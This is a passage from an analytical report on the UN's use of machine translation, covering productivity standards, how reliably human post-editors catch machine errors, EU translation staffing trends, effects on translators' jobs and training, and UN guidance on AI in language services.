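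Even moderate differences between languages in the time saved matter when all translators have to meet the same daily standard. Suppose machine drafts save 40% of drafting time in one language and 15% in another, drafting takes 60% of total translation time, and the drafts need no extra checking. The 20% increase in the standard cuts the time allowed for a page from 83 minutes to 69. Translators in the first language need 63 minutes and finish their seven pages with about 40 minutes to spare. Those in the second need 75 minutes and have to work about 45 minutes longer every day or check their work less.

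One defence of a uniform standard is that it never accounted exactly for differences between languages. Translators working from scratch in the six-language experiment ranged from 8 words a minute in Ukrainian to 18 in Turkish, and the UN expected the same five pages from everyone long before it had machine translation. A single standard is also easy to administer and avoids yearly disputes over which language is hardest. Separate standards would need frequent revision, since one new model could change how the languages rank.

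A lower standard for Arabic would be consistent with equal treatment of the official languages, although some governments might object that hiring more Arabic translators for the same number of words favours one language. Equal treatment is about what delegates receive. If they are to get documents of the same quality on the same day, a service with weaker tools needs more time or more people.

A common standard is therefore defensible as a rough planning average if managers can adjust it for the language and the kind of document. The evidence does not show that AI saves everyone the same amount of time, so that claim cannot justify making the standard a minimum for every individual. The published tests are also too small or too old to prove that Arabic translators are at a disadvantage today.

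The UN could measure how much time machine drafts save, with fairly little extra work, by copying the Commission's method. Each language service would turn off machine drafts for half of every document for a month and record the time spent, including research and checking. If the drafts save 14% of drafting time, working without them on half the text would add about 8% to drafting time that month. If they save 31%, it would add about 22%, and the UN would have much better evidence for its higher standard.

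## Can a person checking machine text really control it?

Professional translators who check machine drafts miss many of the errors in them, including serious ones. In one 2025 experiment, the translators corrected fewer than half of the errors researchers planted. Translators do better when they know the subject well, and a second reader finds much that the first missed. How well a person can control machine text therefore depends heavily on how an office organises the checking.

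Dujarric gives an assurance that a human is always in the loop, and Abdellaoui replies that a checker without enough time, or without the freedom to reject the output, only takes the blame. Both can be right, because errors can get through even when a person approves every page.

### How many errors do people miss?

*QE4PE*, the study of error highlighting, also tested how thoroughly people check. It inserted 13 serious errors into machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian and Dutch. The errors included swapped numbers, a removed negation and altered acronyms. The six professionals who worked without highlights fixed 44% of the errors on average. Three of them missed the removed negation, and five missed the swapped numbers. Nobody corrected three of the four altered acronyms.

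UN staff would probably do better than the six translators in the test, whose software had no glossary or translation memory. A UN translator can look up an acronym in UNTERM, and if the four acronym errors are excluded, the six fixed 61% of the rest. The six also had no reviser to catch what they missed, but neither do UN translators who revise their own work.

Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, counted errors that the software itself had made. Two groups corrected French machine translations of English abstracts about language technology. One group had four translators, linguists and students, and the other had 16 specialists in the field, who were encouraged to correct translations of their own papers.

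| What happened to the machine's errors | Translators' group | Subject specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 54% | 72% |
| Changed, but still wrong | 9% | 8% |
| Left as they were | 37% | 19% |

Four people are too few to represent a profession, and no UN translator knows a report as well as its author does. Wrong terms also made up more than a third of each system's errors, and most delegates could work out what a slightly wrong term meant. But the specialists did better, which suggests that finding errors in technical text takes more than language skills.

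Experienced professionals also miss errors when their only task is to find them. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators marked errors in translated news articles, nearly all of which were machine translations. A translator then reviewed the marks, deleting some and adding others. Translators who reviewed their own marks added 30% more in Chinese to English and 41% more in English to German. Those who reviewed someone else's added 59% and 55%.

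These figures give a rough idea of how much one reading finds. After a second person had added and deleted marks, the first reader's surviving marks made up only 56% to 59% of the list. When the same person read twice, the share was 69% to 75%. Some of the additions were surely matters of taste, but the marks agreed better with those of other translators after the second reading, so many of the additions were probably real errors.

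This result matters for the UN because its translators now revise less than half as much of one another's work as they did in 2019. Translators who reread a machine draft they have corrected themselves will find some of the remaining errors, but probably fewer than a colleague would.

None of these experiments measured how many errors remain when people translate without a machine. People translating unaided also skip lines and misread numbers. In several of the productivity experiments, post-edited translations were at least as good as those written from scratch. The evidence on missed errors therefore does not show that machine drafts have made UN documents worse. But average quality scores are a poor guide to rare, serious errors, because one missing "not" in a ten-page report hardly changes its score.

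### Trust in the machine

People tend to rely too much on automatic advice, which psychologists call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which is mainly about AI systems that check software for security flaws, summarises the research on this bias in people. They make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, for example by accepting a mistranslated sentence, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the software did not flag it.

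Riley and colleagues tested for errors of commission by marking randomly chosen words as major errors where earlier readers had found nothing wrong. The translators kept 13% of the false marks in Chinese to English and 25% in English to German. The typical translator kept fewer, about 9% and 14%, but one kept 79%. Failures were also concentrated in the study by Minder and colleagues, where all the critical errors left after correction were in one text corrected by one translator. A manager who looks only at a service's average quality could easily miss a translator who accepts nearly everything.

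Software warnings help translators fix more errors, but many errors still remain. One kind of highlighting in *QE4PE* marked all 13 planted errors in both languages. Translators who saw it fixed only 60% of them, though this was more than the 44% fixed without highlights. The highlighting also marked between 16% and 20% of the text, so the serious warnings were easy to miss among the others. Most of the translators did not believe that the highlights had helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, so asking staff how well a tool works cannot replace measuring its effect.

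On the published evidence, software cannot yet fully replace a human checker either. In the experiment by Riley and colleagues, translators marked 2.7 times as many errors as two automatic systems did. The systems used models from 2023, and current models probably find many more errors.

People rely less on AI when they have to decide for themselves before they see its answer. A translator who wrote out every sentence first would lose most of the time that machine drafts save, but reading the English and deciding what it means before looking at the draft takes much less time. eLUNa can supply a draft for a single segment when the translator asks for it, which suits this way of working better than filling in every segment by default.

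### Does time pressure make checking worse?

The evidence on time pressure is weaker than Abdellaoui's argument suggests. The faster translators in *QE4PE* improved the machine text about as much as the slower ones. *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020) cites a 1999 experiment in which time pressure sharpened translators' thinking.

The fast translators in *QE4PE* were probably fast by habit, whereas a higher productivity standard mainly affects slower colleagues, who have to speed up. A proper test would have the same people work on similar texts at the old standard of 83 minutes a page and the new one of 69, and count the errors they left in.

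Indirect evidence also suggests that rushing does harm. A review of medical decision software, cited in *Trusting the Tool*, found that the effort checking takes affects whether people follow wrong advice. To verify a quotation in a UN report, a translator has to open the old resolution and find the paragraph. Skipping this step is tempting when the draft reads well and the deadline is close.

### How much a small difference in checking matters

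Suppose a machine draft contains four serious errors in every 10,000 words. A checker who catches 90% of them misses 0.4 per 10,000 words, and one who catches 75% misses 1.0. A translator who meets the new standard for 210 days a year handles about 482,000 words. At that volume, the first checker would miss about 19 serious errors a year and the second about 48.

| Serious errors per 10,000 words of draft | Who checks | Errors left |
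|---|---|---|
| 4 | One person who catches 90% | 0.4 |
| 4 | One person who catches 75% | 1.0 |
| 4 | Two people who each catch 75% | 0.25 |
| 2 | One person who catches 75% | 0.5 |
| 2 | One person who catches 50% | 1.0 |

Two fairly careful readers leave fewer errors than one excellent reader. The figure of 0.25 holds only if the second reader is as likely to spot an error the first has missed as any other error. In practice, both may miss a subtle error, so the real figure would be between 0.25 and 1.0.

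Better software can make up for weaker checking. If the draft has half as many errors, a checker who catches 75% of them leaves almost as few as one who caught 90% in the old drafts. But people may look less carefully when errors become rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. If a similar effect in translation cut the share of errors caught from 75% to 50%, the final text would contain as many errors as it did before the software improved.

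### Why UN texts are hard to check

Someone who compared the translation with the original could see most of the errors in the experiments. But a sentence in a UN document can pass that check and still cause a diplomatic dispute.

Security Council resolution 242 is the classic case of a missing "the". Britain drafted it, and the Council adopted it unanimously on 22 November 1967. The Soviet Union and Arab governments had wanted the text to require Israel's withdrawal from all the territories it had occupied that June, but the British draft left out both "all" and "the". The French text has "des territoires occupés", which includes the definite article. The translators could have avoided it by writing "de territoires occupés", but that would have suggested withdrawal from only some of the territories.

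Governments that want a complete withdrawal point to the French text and to the preamble, which emphasises that acquiring territory by war is inadmissible. Israel and its supporters point to the English text, since diplomats negotiated the draft in English, and to the words the drafters refused to add.

A machine translating the resolution today might well produce "des territoires occupés", since it is the most natural French. The sentence would be fluent and grammatical, so a reviser would notice the problem only by already knowing that the drafters had left out "the" on purpose. Even then, the reviser could not solve it alone, because choosing between two imperfect French versions is partly a political decision. People produced the French text of 1967, so the case does not show that machines handle ambiguity worse than translators do. But a reviser with 29 minutes for a page is unlikely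 to look into the text's negotiating history.

Machine text can also misuse agreed terms. Refugees have rights under the 1951 Refugee Convention that other migrants do not, so a translation that alternates between "refugee" and "migrant" to avoid repetition changes who is covered. The wrong term can still read well, so the reviser has to check every term against earlier documents.

Some small words also have legal effects. In the last hours of the Paris climate conference in December 2015, the United States objected that the final draft of the agreement said developed countries "shall" take the lead with emission targets covering their whole economies. It insisted on "should". Officials treated the word as a drafting mistake and replaced it just before governments adopted the agreement. A translator has to make the same distinction in the other five languages.

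### Documented machine errors

Public evidence of machine errors in finished UN documents is scarce. The UN corrects mistakes in its documents by issuing a corrigendum, which normally gives the right wording without explaining what caused the error. An error corrected only in the Arabic version could have come from a machine draft, a tired translator or a late change to the English.

Most known machine errors come from output that nobody had checked, such as the UN transcript that gives Yoshua Bengio two wrong first names. In January 2020 Facebook apologised after its software rendered Xi Jinping's name as an obscenity when translating Burmese posts about his visit to Myanmar, some of them from the official page of the country's leader, Aung San Suu Kyi. Any checker would have caught that error. A wrong but plausible number in an official document is more dangerous and far less likely to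 make the news.

Minder and colleagues tested three translation systems on scientific abstracts. Only eTranslation, the European Commission's own system, produced hallucinations, meaning text with no basis in the original. Because the test did not use Commission documents, it is little guide to how often this happens in the Commission's work. It does show that a system built for a public institution is not necessarily safer than a commercial one.

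Serious errors also occurred before machine drafts. Governments adopted the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, in July 1998, and by January 2002 the UN had issued six sets of corrections to it.

### What real control requires

A checker needs enough time to compare every sentence with the original and look up whatever is doubtful. Time that is sufficient on average can be too short for a difficult text, because a new treaty needs far more checking than a budget report full of repeated sentences. Managers would have to allow more time for harder texts, or at least not penalise the people assigned to them.

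The checker also has to know both languages and something about the subject. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025), people who did not know both languages relied too much on machine translations, mainly because they had no way of judging them rather than because they were confident the translations were right. UN revisers have the language skills and the original text, but they may lack the background to a negotiation, so they need to be able to reach the editor or the department that wrote the document before it goes out.

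UN translators already have the authority, in a narrow sense, to discard a machine sentence and write their own, but the productivity standard gives a page the same credit either way. The hypothetical translator with good drafts needs 63 minutes a page and finishes the day's seven pages with 40 minutes to spare. Translating a page from scratch takes 83 minutes, so rejecting the drafts for two pages uses up the spare time. After that, each rejected draft means unpaid overtime or a missed target. This is the most concrete support for Abdellaoui's point that people must be able to reject output without consequences. Giving extra credit for pages with unusable drafts would largely solve the problem, though managers would need a way to confirm that the drafts were bad.

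Checkers also need to find out which errors they missed. Participants in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* became more careful about relying on translations after experiencing the effects of errors. Revision used to give UN translators this kind of feedback every day. Those who now clear their own work may hear about an error only if a delegate complains.

### Who answers for an error?

UN translations do not carry the translator's name. The Secretariat issues and corrects them. A government harmed by a mistranslation can ask for a correction, but it cannot sue the translator, because a 1946 convention makes both the UN and its staff immune from lawsuits over their official work.

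Freelancers elsewhere are more exposed. The *AUSIT Position Statement* (Hlavac, 2025), from Australia's professional association for translators and interpreters, states that human translators are liable for any errors in their work. The association also wants translation companies and agencies to tell translators and revisers when AI has produced the first draft, so that they can decide whether to work on it.

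Within the UN, staff answer to their managers, mainly through performance appraisals. Staff rules allow the organisation to recover money from an employee only for misconduct that was at least grossly negligent, and an ordinary missed error falls well short of that. Someone blamed for a missed error therefore mostly risks a poor appraisal or harm to their career. The blame falls most naturally on the last person to clear the text, who may have had no say in the software, the deadline or the decision to do without a second reader.

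Tatiana Valovaya, who heads the UN Office at Geneva, where Abdellaoui works, told a media summit in Beijing on 7 November 2026 that AI can assist human judgement but cannot replace human responsibility. She was talking about journalism, as the Beijing Daily reported in *联合国副秘书长：人工智能可辅助人类作出判断，但不能取代人的责任* (2026). Applied to translation, the principle would hold the managers who choose the software and set the pace responsible, as well as the translator. An investigation of a serious error could therefore record where the draft came from, how much time the translator had and whether anyone else read the text.

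### What the UN's quality controls can detect

Revision is the control most likely to catch a fluent mistranslation, because the reviser compares the translation with the original. Editors provide another check when they compare the language versions of resolutions. For years, the General Assembly has asked the Secretariat to keep enough senior staff to check contractors' translations. A machine draft may get less scrutiny than a contractor's translation if the translator who corrects it also clears it for issue.

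Delegate surveys detect problems like clumsy sentences, unfamiliar terms and late documents. But most delegates read only one language version, so their ratings could stay as high as they were in 2024 even if the number of serious errors doubled.

Counting corrigenda that affect a single language would take little effort, and a sudden rise would be a useful warning. A low count would be less informative, because corrigenda cover only errors that someone noticed and thought worth correcting.

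A more reliable method would be to have revisers check a random sample of issued translations against the originals. To distinguish a rate of 0.4 serious errors per 10,000 words from a rate of 1.0, a language service would need a sample of roughly 300,000 words, which would contain about 12 errors at the lower rate and 30 at the higher one. At the new standard for revision, this would take one reviser about 55 working days, or a quarter of a working year. The reviser would miss some errors too, so the count would be a minimum. The service could also record which pages began as machine drafts and compare their error rate with that of pages people had translated from scratch.

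## What has happened to translators' jobs and recruitment elsewhere?

Two European Union translation services that adopted machine translation early now employ fewer people than they once did, largely because they did not replace everyone who left. Freelancers and beginners have fared worse than permanent staff. This is fairly reassuring for UN translators who already have posts, but less so for a service that will need new revisers in ten years.

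### The European Commission's translators

The European Commission's Directorate-General for Translation is the closest match for the UN's language services. It employs permanent officials, translates mostly legal and official texts, and works in 24 languages with equal legal force. Its translators have had translation memory since 1997, according to the Commission. In June 2018 it launched neural engines in its own system, eTranslation, and that year two thirds of its translators regularly used machine translation.

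Politico reported in 2023 that the department had shrunk from about 2,450 staff to 2,000 in a decade. The next table starts in 2018, the year neural translation arrived. The 2018 figures come from the European Commission's *2018 Annual Activity Report* (2019), the 2024 figures from the brochure *Translating for Europe*, and the 2025 figures from the Commission's *Key figures for 2025* (2026). The 2018 staff figure is an estimate based on the department's statement that the 44 posts it gave up that year were 2% of its total.

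| | 2018 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | about 2,200 | 1,944 | 1,895 |
| Pages translated | 2,255,000 | 2,344,000 | 2,499,000 |
| Share outsourced | 29.6% | 30% | 36% |
| Pages translated in-house | 1.59m | 1.64m | 1.60m |
| In-house pages per employee | about 720 | 844 | 844 |
| Pages processed by eTranslation | 41m | 764m | 890m |

Between 2018 and 2025 the department's output grew by 11% while its staff shrank by about 14%. Contractors translated nearly all the additional pages. Employees also produced about 17% more pages each, on average. Machine translation probably accounts for some of this gain, but translation memory helped too, and could already supply about a third of the text in 2018.

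Output per employee did not rise from 2024 to 2025, although eTranslation processed 17% more pages. The department had 49 fewer people and sent about 196,000 more pages to contractors. It seems to have made up for the lost staff that year by buying more translation rather than by using software to produce more per employee.

The eTranslation totals are a poor guide to translators' jobs because most users are not translators. In 2018 the Commission's other departments ran 2.6 million pages through the system, more than the translation department produced. Much of that was probably text that officials wanted to read but would never have sent to a translator. Meanwhile, demand for official translations kept growing, since a machine draft cannot serve as one of the 24 authentic versions of a law.

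### How much came from general cuts?

Some of the jobs were lost to general staff cuts unrelated to translation. In 2013 the EU institutions agreed to cut 5% of their posts by 2017, to offset the extra capacity from a longer working week at the same pay. According to the European Court of Auditors' *Rapid case review on the implementation of the 5 % reduction*, the Commission cut all 1,254 posts required of it. The institutions made these cuts by abolishing vacant posts and not replacing people who left.

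If the translation department took a proportionate share, it lost about 120 posts this way. It gave up the 44 posts in 2018 under another Commission-wide decision. Together, these losses would make up about 30% of the 555 jobs it lost between 2013 and 2025, and later Commission-wide rounds may have added to that.

General cuts probably don't explain all of the department's losses, because it shrank faster than the Commission as a whole. It lost roughly 10% of its staff between 2013 and 2018, while the Commission's posts fell by 5.2% between 2012 and 2017. The staff union Renouveau & Démocratie complained in *DGT* that the cuts were deeper there than in any other department. The union also claims, in *The DGT outsourcing project*, that the department has lost half its workforce since 2004, but gives no source.

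Technology was part of the official reasoning for the cuts. When translators petitioned against further cuts, Hahn (2020), the commissioner responsible for the department, replied that he supported combining language technology, simpler procedures and freelance contractors, with temporary staff for flexibility. He did not say how many jobs each would save.

Contractors could not always take on the extra work. In the spring of 2018 the department had to translate more than 186,000 pages of proposals for the EU's long-term budget, and some contractors turned work down, so staff had to do much more of it themselves. The department had hoped to outsource 37% of its pages by 2020, but was still outsourcing 36% in 2025.

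Support staff can lose their posts before the software meant to help them works. In June 2026 the Council of the EU, where member governments meet, planned to remove 46 secretarial and clerical posts from its translation units, keeping only 12 of them in a mobile team. According to Union Syndicale's *LING Restructuring* (2026), managers justified the plan by citing a tool for automating formatting that was not yet in operation. The union is a party to the dispute, but if its account is right, the Council is relying on savings that nobody has measured.

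### The EU Translation Centre

The EU's Translation Centre, in Luxembourg, gets most of its income from what agencies and institutions pay for its translations. It expects these clients to pay €39.5 million in 2027, 9.4% less than in its 2026 budget, and to order 5.6% fewer pages. Its preliminary draft budget, *Avant-projet de budget 2027* (2026), explains that income will fall faster than pages mainly because clients are choosing cheaper services and more automation.

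The Centre's 2027 prices per page are €91.50 for standard translation, €51.50 for lightly post-edited machine translation, and €0.30 for raw machine translation. A client that switches 1,000 pages from standard translation to light post-editing pays €40,000 less. If it chooses raw output, the Centre earns €300 instead of €91,500.

The 9.4% overstates the decline, because the 2026 budget was too optimistic. The forecast is only 2.6% lower than what clients paid in 2025. The EU's asylum agency alone accounts for 37% of the drop from the 2026 budget, and an agency may order fewer translations for reasons unrelated to AI. But the forecast also assumes that the Commission will pay the Centre €7.5 million, more than twice what it paid in 2025. If it doesn't, the decline will be much steeper.

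In its *Draft Single Programming Document 2027-2029* (2026), the Translation Centre says it saved money by not replacing some retiring staff and by delaying recruitment, both to offset rising fixed costs and to prepare for changes in translation technology, including AI. Abdellaoui describes the same approach at the UN, but the UN's budget papers give no such explanation for vacant language posts.

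At the end of 2025 the Centre had 162 staff for 193 posts. It had 233 posts in 2009, but most of the reduction came before large language models, since its 2018 budget covered only 195 staff, according to Slator. The number of posts has hardly changed since then, but more of them are vacant. The Centre wants translators to post-edit 70% of the pages it sells by 2027, up from 9% in 2021.

Contractors have lost more than staff have. The Centre set aside about €14.9 million for operations in 2018, mostly for outsourced translation, and plans to spend €6.2 million in 2027. Its staff costs are still rising, and it is asking for €8.5 million from the EU budget to cover the gap.

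The remaining translators say their workload has not eased, even though the number of pages has fallen. A union surveyed the staff in March 2025, and 73% responded. Among the translators, 77% found their workload unsustainable. Some told Paperjam, a Luxembourg business magazine, that managers often don't replace staff who leave unless a team drops below two or three people. One translator put the workload at 500% or 600% of normal, but also said that daily output had risen from about eight pages to well over ten, a much smaller increase. Management replied that it had enough people to cover the work and that it discouraged overtime. It also cited its own 2024 survey, in which 74% of staff rated their well-being at six or more out of ten.

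The Centre's clients can save money by accepting a worse translation, whereas the Commission has to publish its laws in every official language. The UN is closer to the Commission in this respect, because delegates do not pay by the page and governments insist on all six language versions.

### What labour-market studies have found

In the United States, translator employment grew more slowly where people took up machine translation faster. In *Lost in Translation* (2025), the economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared 695 local labour markets between 2010 and 2023 by how much people used Google Translate. Where its use rose by an extra percentage point, growth in translator employment was about 0.7 percentage points lower. They estimate that the country would otherwise have gained some 28,000 more translation jobs over the period.

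These are mostly jobs that employers never created, so their loss need not mean that anyone was dismissed. Places that adopted Google Translate quickly may also differ in other ways, such as their industries or the languages their residents speak. Most of the period came before ChatGPT, so the study mainly covers older, weaker software.

Freelancers have seen faster changes. Ole Teutloff and colleagues, in *Winners and Losers of Generative AI* (2025), analysed more than three million job postings on a freelancing platform. After ChatGPT's release, demand for skills it could replace, such as writing and translation, fell 20% to 50% below the level expected from earlier trends. The drop was steepest for jobs lasting one to three weeks. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers and translators, 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative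 AI. People who have lost work may be more likely to answer such a survey, but the platform data also show a fall in demand.

Less evidence exists on young translators in particular, so the best guide is research on beginners in general. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied payroll records covering millions of American workers. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger (2025) found that, among some 285,000 American firms, those that adopted generative AI employed fewer juniors than comparable firms, mainly because they hired fewer.

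By contrast, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) detected no significant effect of AI chatbots on pay or hours in Denmark. They linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records. The occupations did not include translators, and the data ended in 2024. AI has improved enormously since then, so these results may be of little use for predicting the next few years.

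### What applies to the UN

Employers who need fewer translators usually cut freelance budgets and recruitment first, because permanent staff have job protection. The EU Translation Centre cut both. At the European Commission, 121 permanent officials left the translation department in 2018 and only 45 joined, while the number of temporary and contract staff grew by 26.

Spending on temporary translators at the UN also fell first, but the cash shortage is enough to explain that. The Centre's managers, by contrast, gave AI as one of their reasons.

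Job losses at the UN probably won't match those among freelancers. A company may accept free machine translation to understand a supplier's email, but the UN can't issue a resolution that way. The studies are more useful as a warning about who loses work first. A UN language service could keep all its experienced translators and still have almost no beginners.

### Who will become a reviser?

The UN recruits its permanent translators mainly through competitive examinations, which it holds separately for each language. Candidates who pass go on a roster and wait for a vacancy. A service can therefore have qualified candidates on its roster and still gain no junior translators if it has no money to hire them.

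A hypothetical language service with eight junior translators and 16 revisers shows how slowly the damage appears. Each year it hires one junior, promotes one with eight years' experience to reviser and loses one reviser to retirement. It then stops hiring for four years.

| | Juniors | Revisers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the freeze | 8 | 16 |
| End of year 4, when hiring resumes | 4 | 16 |
| End of year 8 | 4 | 16 |
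| End of year 12 | 8 | 12 |

For the first eight years the service keeps all its revisers, because it can promote the juniors it hired before the freeze. Over the next four years it has nobody ready to promote and loses a quarter of its revisers, by which time the managers who stopped hiring may have retired.

Retirements at the UN can also bunch together. In 2018 the UN raised the mandatory retirement age to 65 for staff who had joined under earlier rules, which delayed departures for a few years. Early separation programmes like the one in 2025 bring departures forward. They tend to attract people close to retirement, who in a translation service are often revisers.

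The service could hire experienced translators from outside to fill the gap. This may be easier than before, because the weak freelance market has left good translators looking for work, but they would still have to learn the UN's terminology and the history of its texts. If the freelance market stays weak for long, fewer people will enter the profession and become experienced translators.

The Commission's Irish service shows how hard it can be to expand quickly. It had 11 translators in 2015 and wanted 25 by the end of 2018, but had 21 by then, some of them on temporary contracts. When the EU announced a recruitment competition that year, 190 people expressed interest, but 91 met the entry requirements and sat the translation tests. Irish has far fewer speakers than any UN official language, so the UN should find candidates more easily, but it still needs people who can pass a difficult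 examination, and they take years to train.

### Fewer language students

Enrolments in foreign language courses at American colleges and universities fell 16.6% between 2016 and 2021, according to the Modern Language Association. ChatGPT did not exist yet, so it can't have caused this drop. The figure covers language courses in general, not translation degrees, but translation schools recruit from people who have learned languages well.

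One of the best-known translation schools is closing. In August 2025 Middlebury College announced that it would wind down the graduate programmes at its institute in Monterey, California, after years of financial losses and falling enrolment. The institute trains translators and interpreters and has had an agreement with the UN to prepare students for UN language examinations. It also teaches other subjects, such as nonproliferation, so its closure does not prove that students have lost interest in translation.

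The UN has similar agreements with universities on several continents, which gives it some influence over what future candidates learn. It also leads an annual meeting of more than 80 international organisations that use language services. According to the European Commission's *International cooperation in language services* (2026), the 2026 agenda included recruitment and skills, and the group has a task force for contacts with universities. But DGACM cut back its own training and outreach in 2024 to save money. Partner universities can't do much to help the UN replace departing staff if it has no traineeships or jobs to offer their graduates.

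### Does post-editing stop people from learning?

People who only correct machine drafts get less practice working out how to express an idea in another language. The worry that they will be worse revisers is reasonable, but the best evidence on skill loss comes from other fields.

In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues followed experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may have contributed. Still, if experts can lose some of their skill within months, long experience may not fully protect today's revisers from the same loss.

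Beginners may never acquire the skill. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than those without AI, but 17% worse on a later examination taken without it. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did even better in practice, and about as well in the examination as those who had practised without AI.

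The second chatbot is the best argument that training can adapt. A trainee could translate a paragraph alone, then compare it with the machine's version and defend the differences to a reviser. Trainees could also practise on drafts with planted errors and learn straight away what they had missed.

Translators have adapted to new tools before. Someone who joined the Commission in 2000 has worked with translation memory for an entire career and may well be a senior reviser today. Translation memory mostly supplied sentences that colleagues had translated, and it left new sentences to the translator. Machine translation, however, also drafts the new sentences, which teach a beginner the most.

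Universities and employers are already changing their training. The Commission gave technology more weight when it prepared the 2019 round of its European Master's in Translation, a network of university programmes. The EU Translation Centre plans mentoring and job shadowing. A European Language Council paper, summarised in the Institute of Translation and Interpreting's *AI for Translation and Interpreting* (2025), discusses whether and how to include generative AI in translation courses. There is little evidence so far on how well people trained this way revise translations.

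The UN plans to test candidates' post-editing skills when it recruits translators, which makes sense because post-editing is now much of the job. A good test would include fluent sentences with wrong numbers or missing negations, because professionals missed many such errors in experiments. It should also have candidates translate a passage without machine help. Otherwise, the UN might hire people who can improve a draft but can't tell when to discard it.

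Keeping up unaided practice after recruitment would take little of a service's capacity. Suppose a service of 20 translators has four juniors, who each spend one day a week translating without machine drafts and produce half as much on those days. The service loses the equivalent of 0.4 of a translator. Having a reviser check those pages takes roughly another 0.2, based on the UN's own weighting of revision, so the total is about 3% of capacity. Managers would also have to exempt those days from the productivity standard, since otherwise the juniors would have to make up the missing pages during the rest of the week.

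## What rules apply, and what say do staff have?

The UN system's guidance on AI in translation is advisory, so a translator cannot use it to overrule a manager. The Secretariat's binding rules entitle staff to be consulted about their working conditions but not to bargain over them. They also protect people who hold posts much better than they protect vacated posts. Even so, the Secretary-General could meet most of Abdellaoui's seven demands, at least in part, without asking member states for anything.

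### The guidance on AI

In 2022 the UN Chief Executives Board (CEB) endorsed ten principles for the ethical use of AI. One calls for human oversight, including the ability to override a system or decide not to use it. Others call for impact assessments and for consulting the people affected. Several of Abdellaoui's demands are firmer versions of these principles.

A task force then worked on turning the principles into a model policy. In the task force's terms of reference, UN CEB (2024) asked it to describe how organisations should evaluate, direct and monitor their use of AI. The model policy followed in October 2024. It is a template, and each organisation decides whether to adopt it and what to change.

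Staff had some influence on that text. Razali and Eales list two staff federations, FICSA and UNISERV, as members of the task force alongside 20 organisations in *HLCM Task Force on the use of AI in the UN System*. FICSA wanted consultation with staff at large, priority for retraining, and enough checks to keep AI errors out of publications. It also remarked that the task force was heavy on IT and legal people. FICSA reported that the co-chairs received its input favourably. A third federation, CCISUA, to which the Geneva staff union has long belonged, is not listed as a member.

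The guidance for language services, by contrast, came out of a search for savings. In February 2025 the CEB's management committee asked UN organisations for ways to save money and received more than a hundred ideas, of which it kept 18. One, known as O2, is a shared arrangement for AI-powered language services, led by the UN Secretariat, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). UN CEB's *HLCM Far-Reaching Efficiency Initiatives* describes two strands of work, one to find and try out uses of AI and the other to write shared policies on translation and interpreting.

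By late October 2025, 28 organisations were taking part. Cherith Norman Chalet, a senior official in DGACM, was to lead the policy guidance and an inventory of tools, according to UN CEB's *Digital & Technology Network (DTN) 29* (2025). The language-services framework, whose full title begins "Framework for a Model Policy on the Use of AI", very probably came out of this work. Abdellaoui criticised the framework in December 2026, soon after the CEB endorsed it.

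Abdellaoui reports that the framework encourages organisations to consult their staff and acknowledges the risk of "de-professionalization of the workforce". This means skilled work losing its professional character, as when someone trained to write translations mostly approves them. She says the framework contains no commitments on how many people the UN will keep or hire, or how much work each of them will have. She adds that managers can still base productivity standards on assumed gains, and that staff representatives have no binding role. She quotes only the phrase about de-professionalization, so readers cannot check the rest of her summary from her article.

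Abdellaoui is almost certainly right about the guarantees, because the CEB could not give any. Its members run their organisations, but governments approve the posts, and a non-binding text cannot commit anyone to fill them. The CEB could have recommended safeguards, such as measuring the time saved in each language before raising a standard. If Abdellaoui's summary is accurate, it recommended none, and that is a fairer criticism than the lack of guarantees.

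The acknowledgement still helps staff. Executives with an interest in playing down the risk have admitted in writing that it exists, so a staff representative no longer has to argue the point.

### The savings targets behind the framework

O2 aims to cut the cost of translation workflows by 20% to 75%. It also aims to use AI interpreting in at least 10% of meetings, either with member states' approval or where there would otherwise be no interpretation. UN CEB says that its efficiency measures are "not a proxy for across-the-board cuts" and that participation is voluntary.

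Since most of DGACM's budget goes on staff, a translation workflow can hardly become 20% cheaper unless each page takes less staff time. Staff numbers need not fall, because O2 also aims to expand multilingual content and the same people could translate more. But the programme includes a figure for savings and none for staffing, so Abdellaoui's worry about where the gains will go is reasonable.

ITU's accounts suggest that the savings will be hard to achieve. *Implementation of Resolution 154 (Rev. Bucharest, 2022) and Resolution 1372* (2025) reports that the agency spent 13.2 million Swiss francs on translation and associated services in 2019 and 11.4 million in 2024. But ITU also translated fewer pages, so the cost per page fell only 3%, from about 277 francs to 268, before allowing for inflation. Between those years, it was above 300 in 2021 and 2022, then fell to 253 in 2023. This is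 a rough measure, because "associated services" covers more than translation, and the figures end before the newest models. Still, although ITU has its own neural translation tool and helped to design O2, by 2024 it was far short of the lower end of the target.

ITU also tested AI interpreting and found that it was not yet good enough for formal meetings, including negotiations. According to an ITU record, a senior official told an ITU council working group that technology had a significant role in giving people equal access to content on a limited budget, but that quality still mattered most.

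### Firmer rules in some agencies

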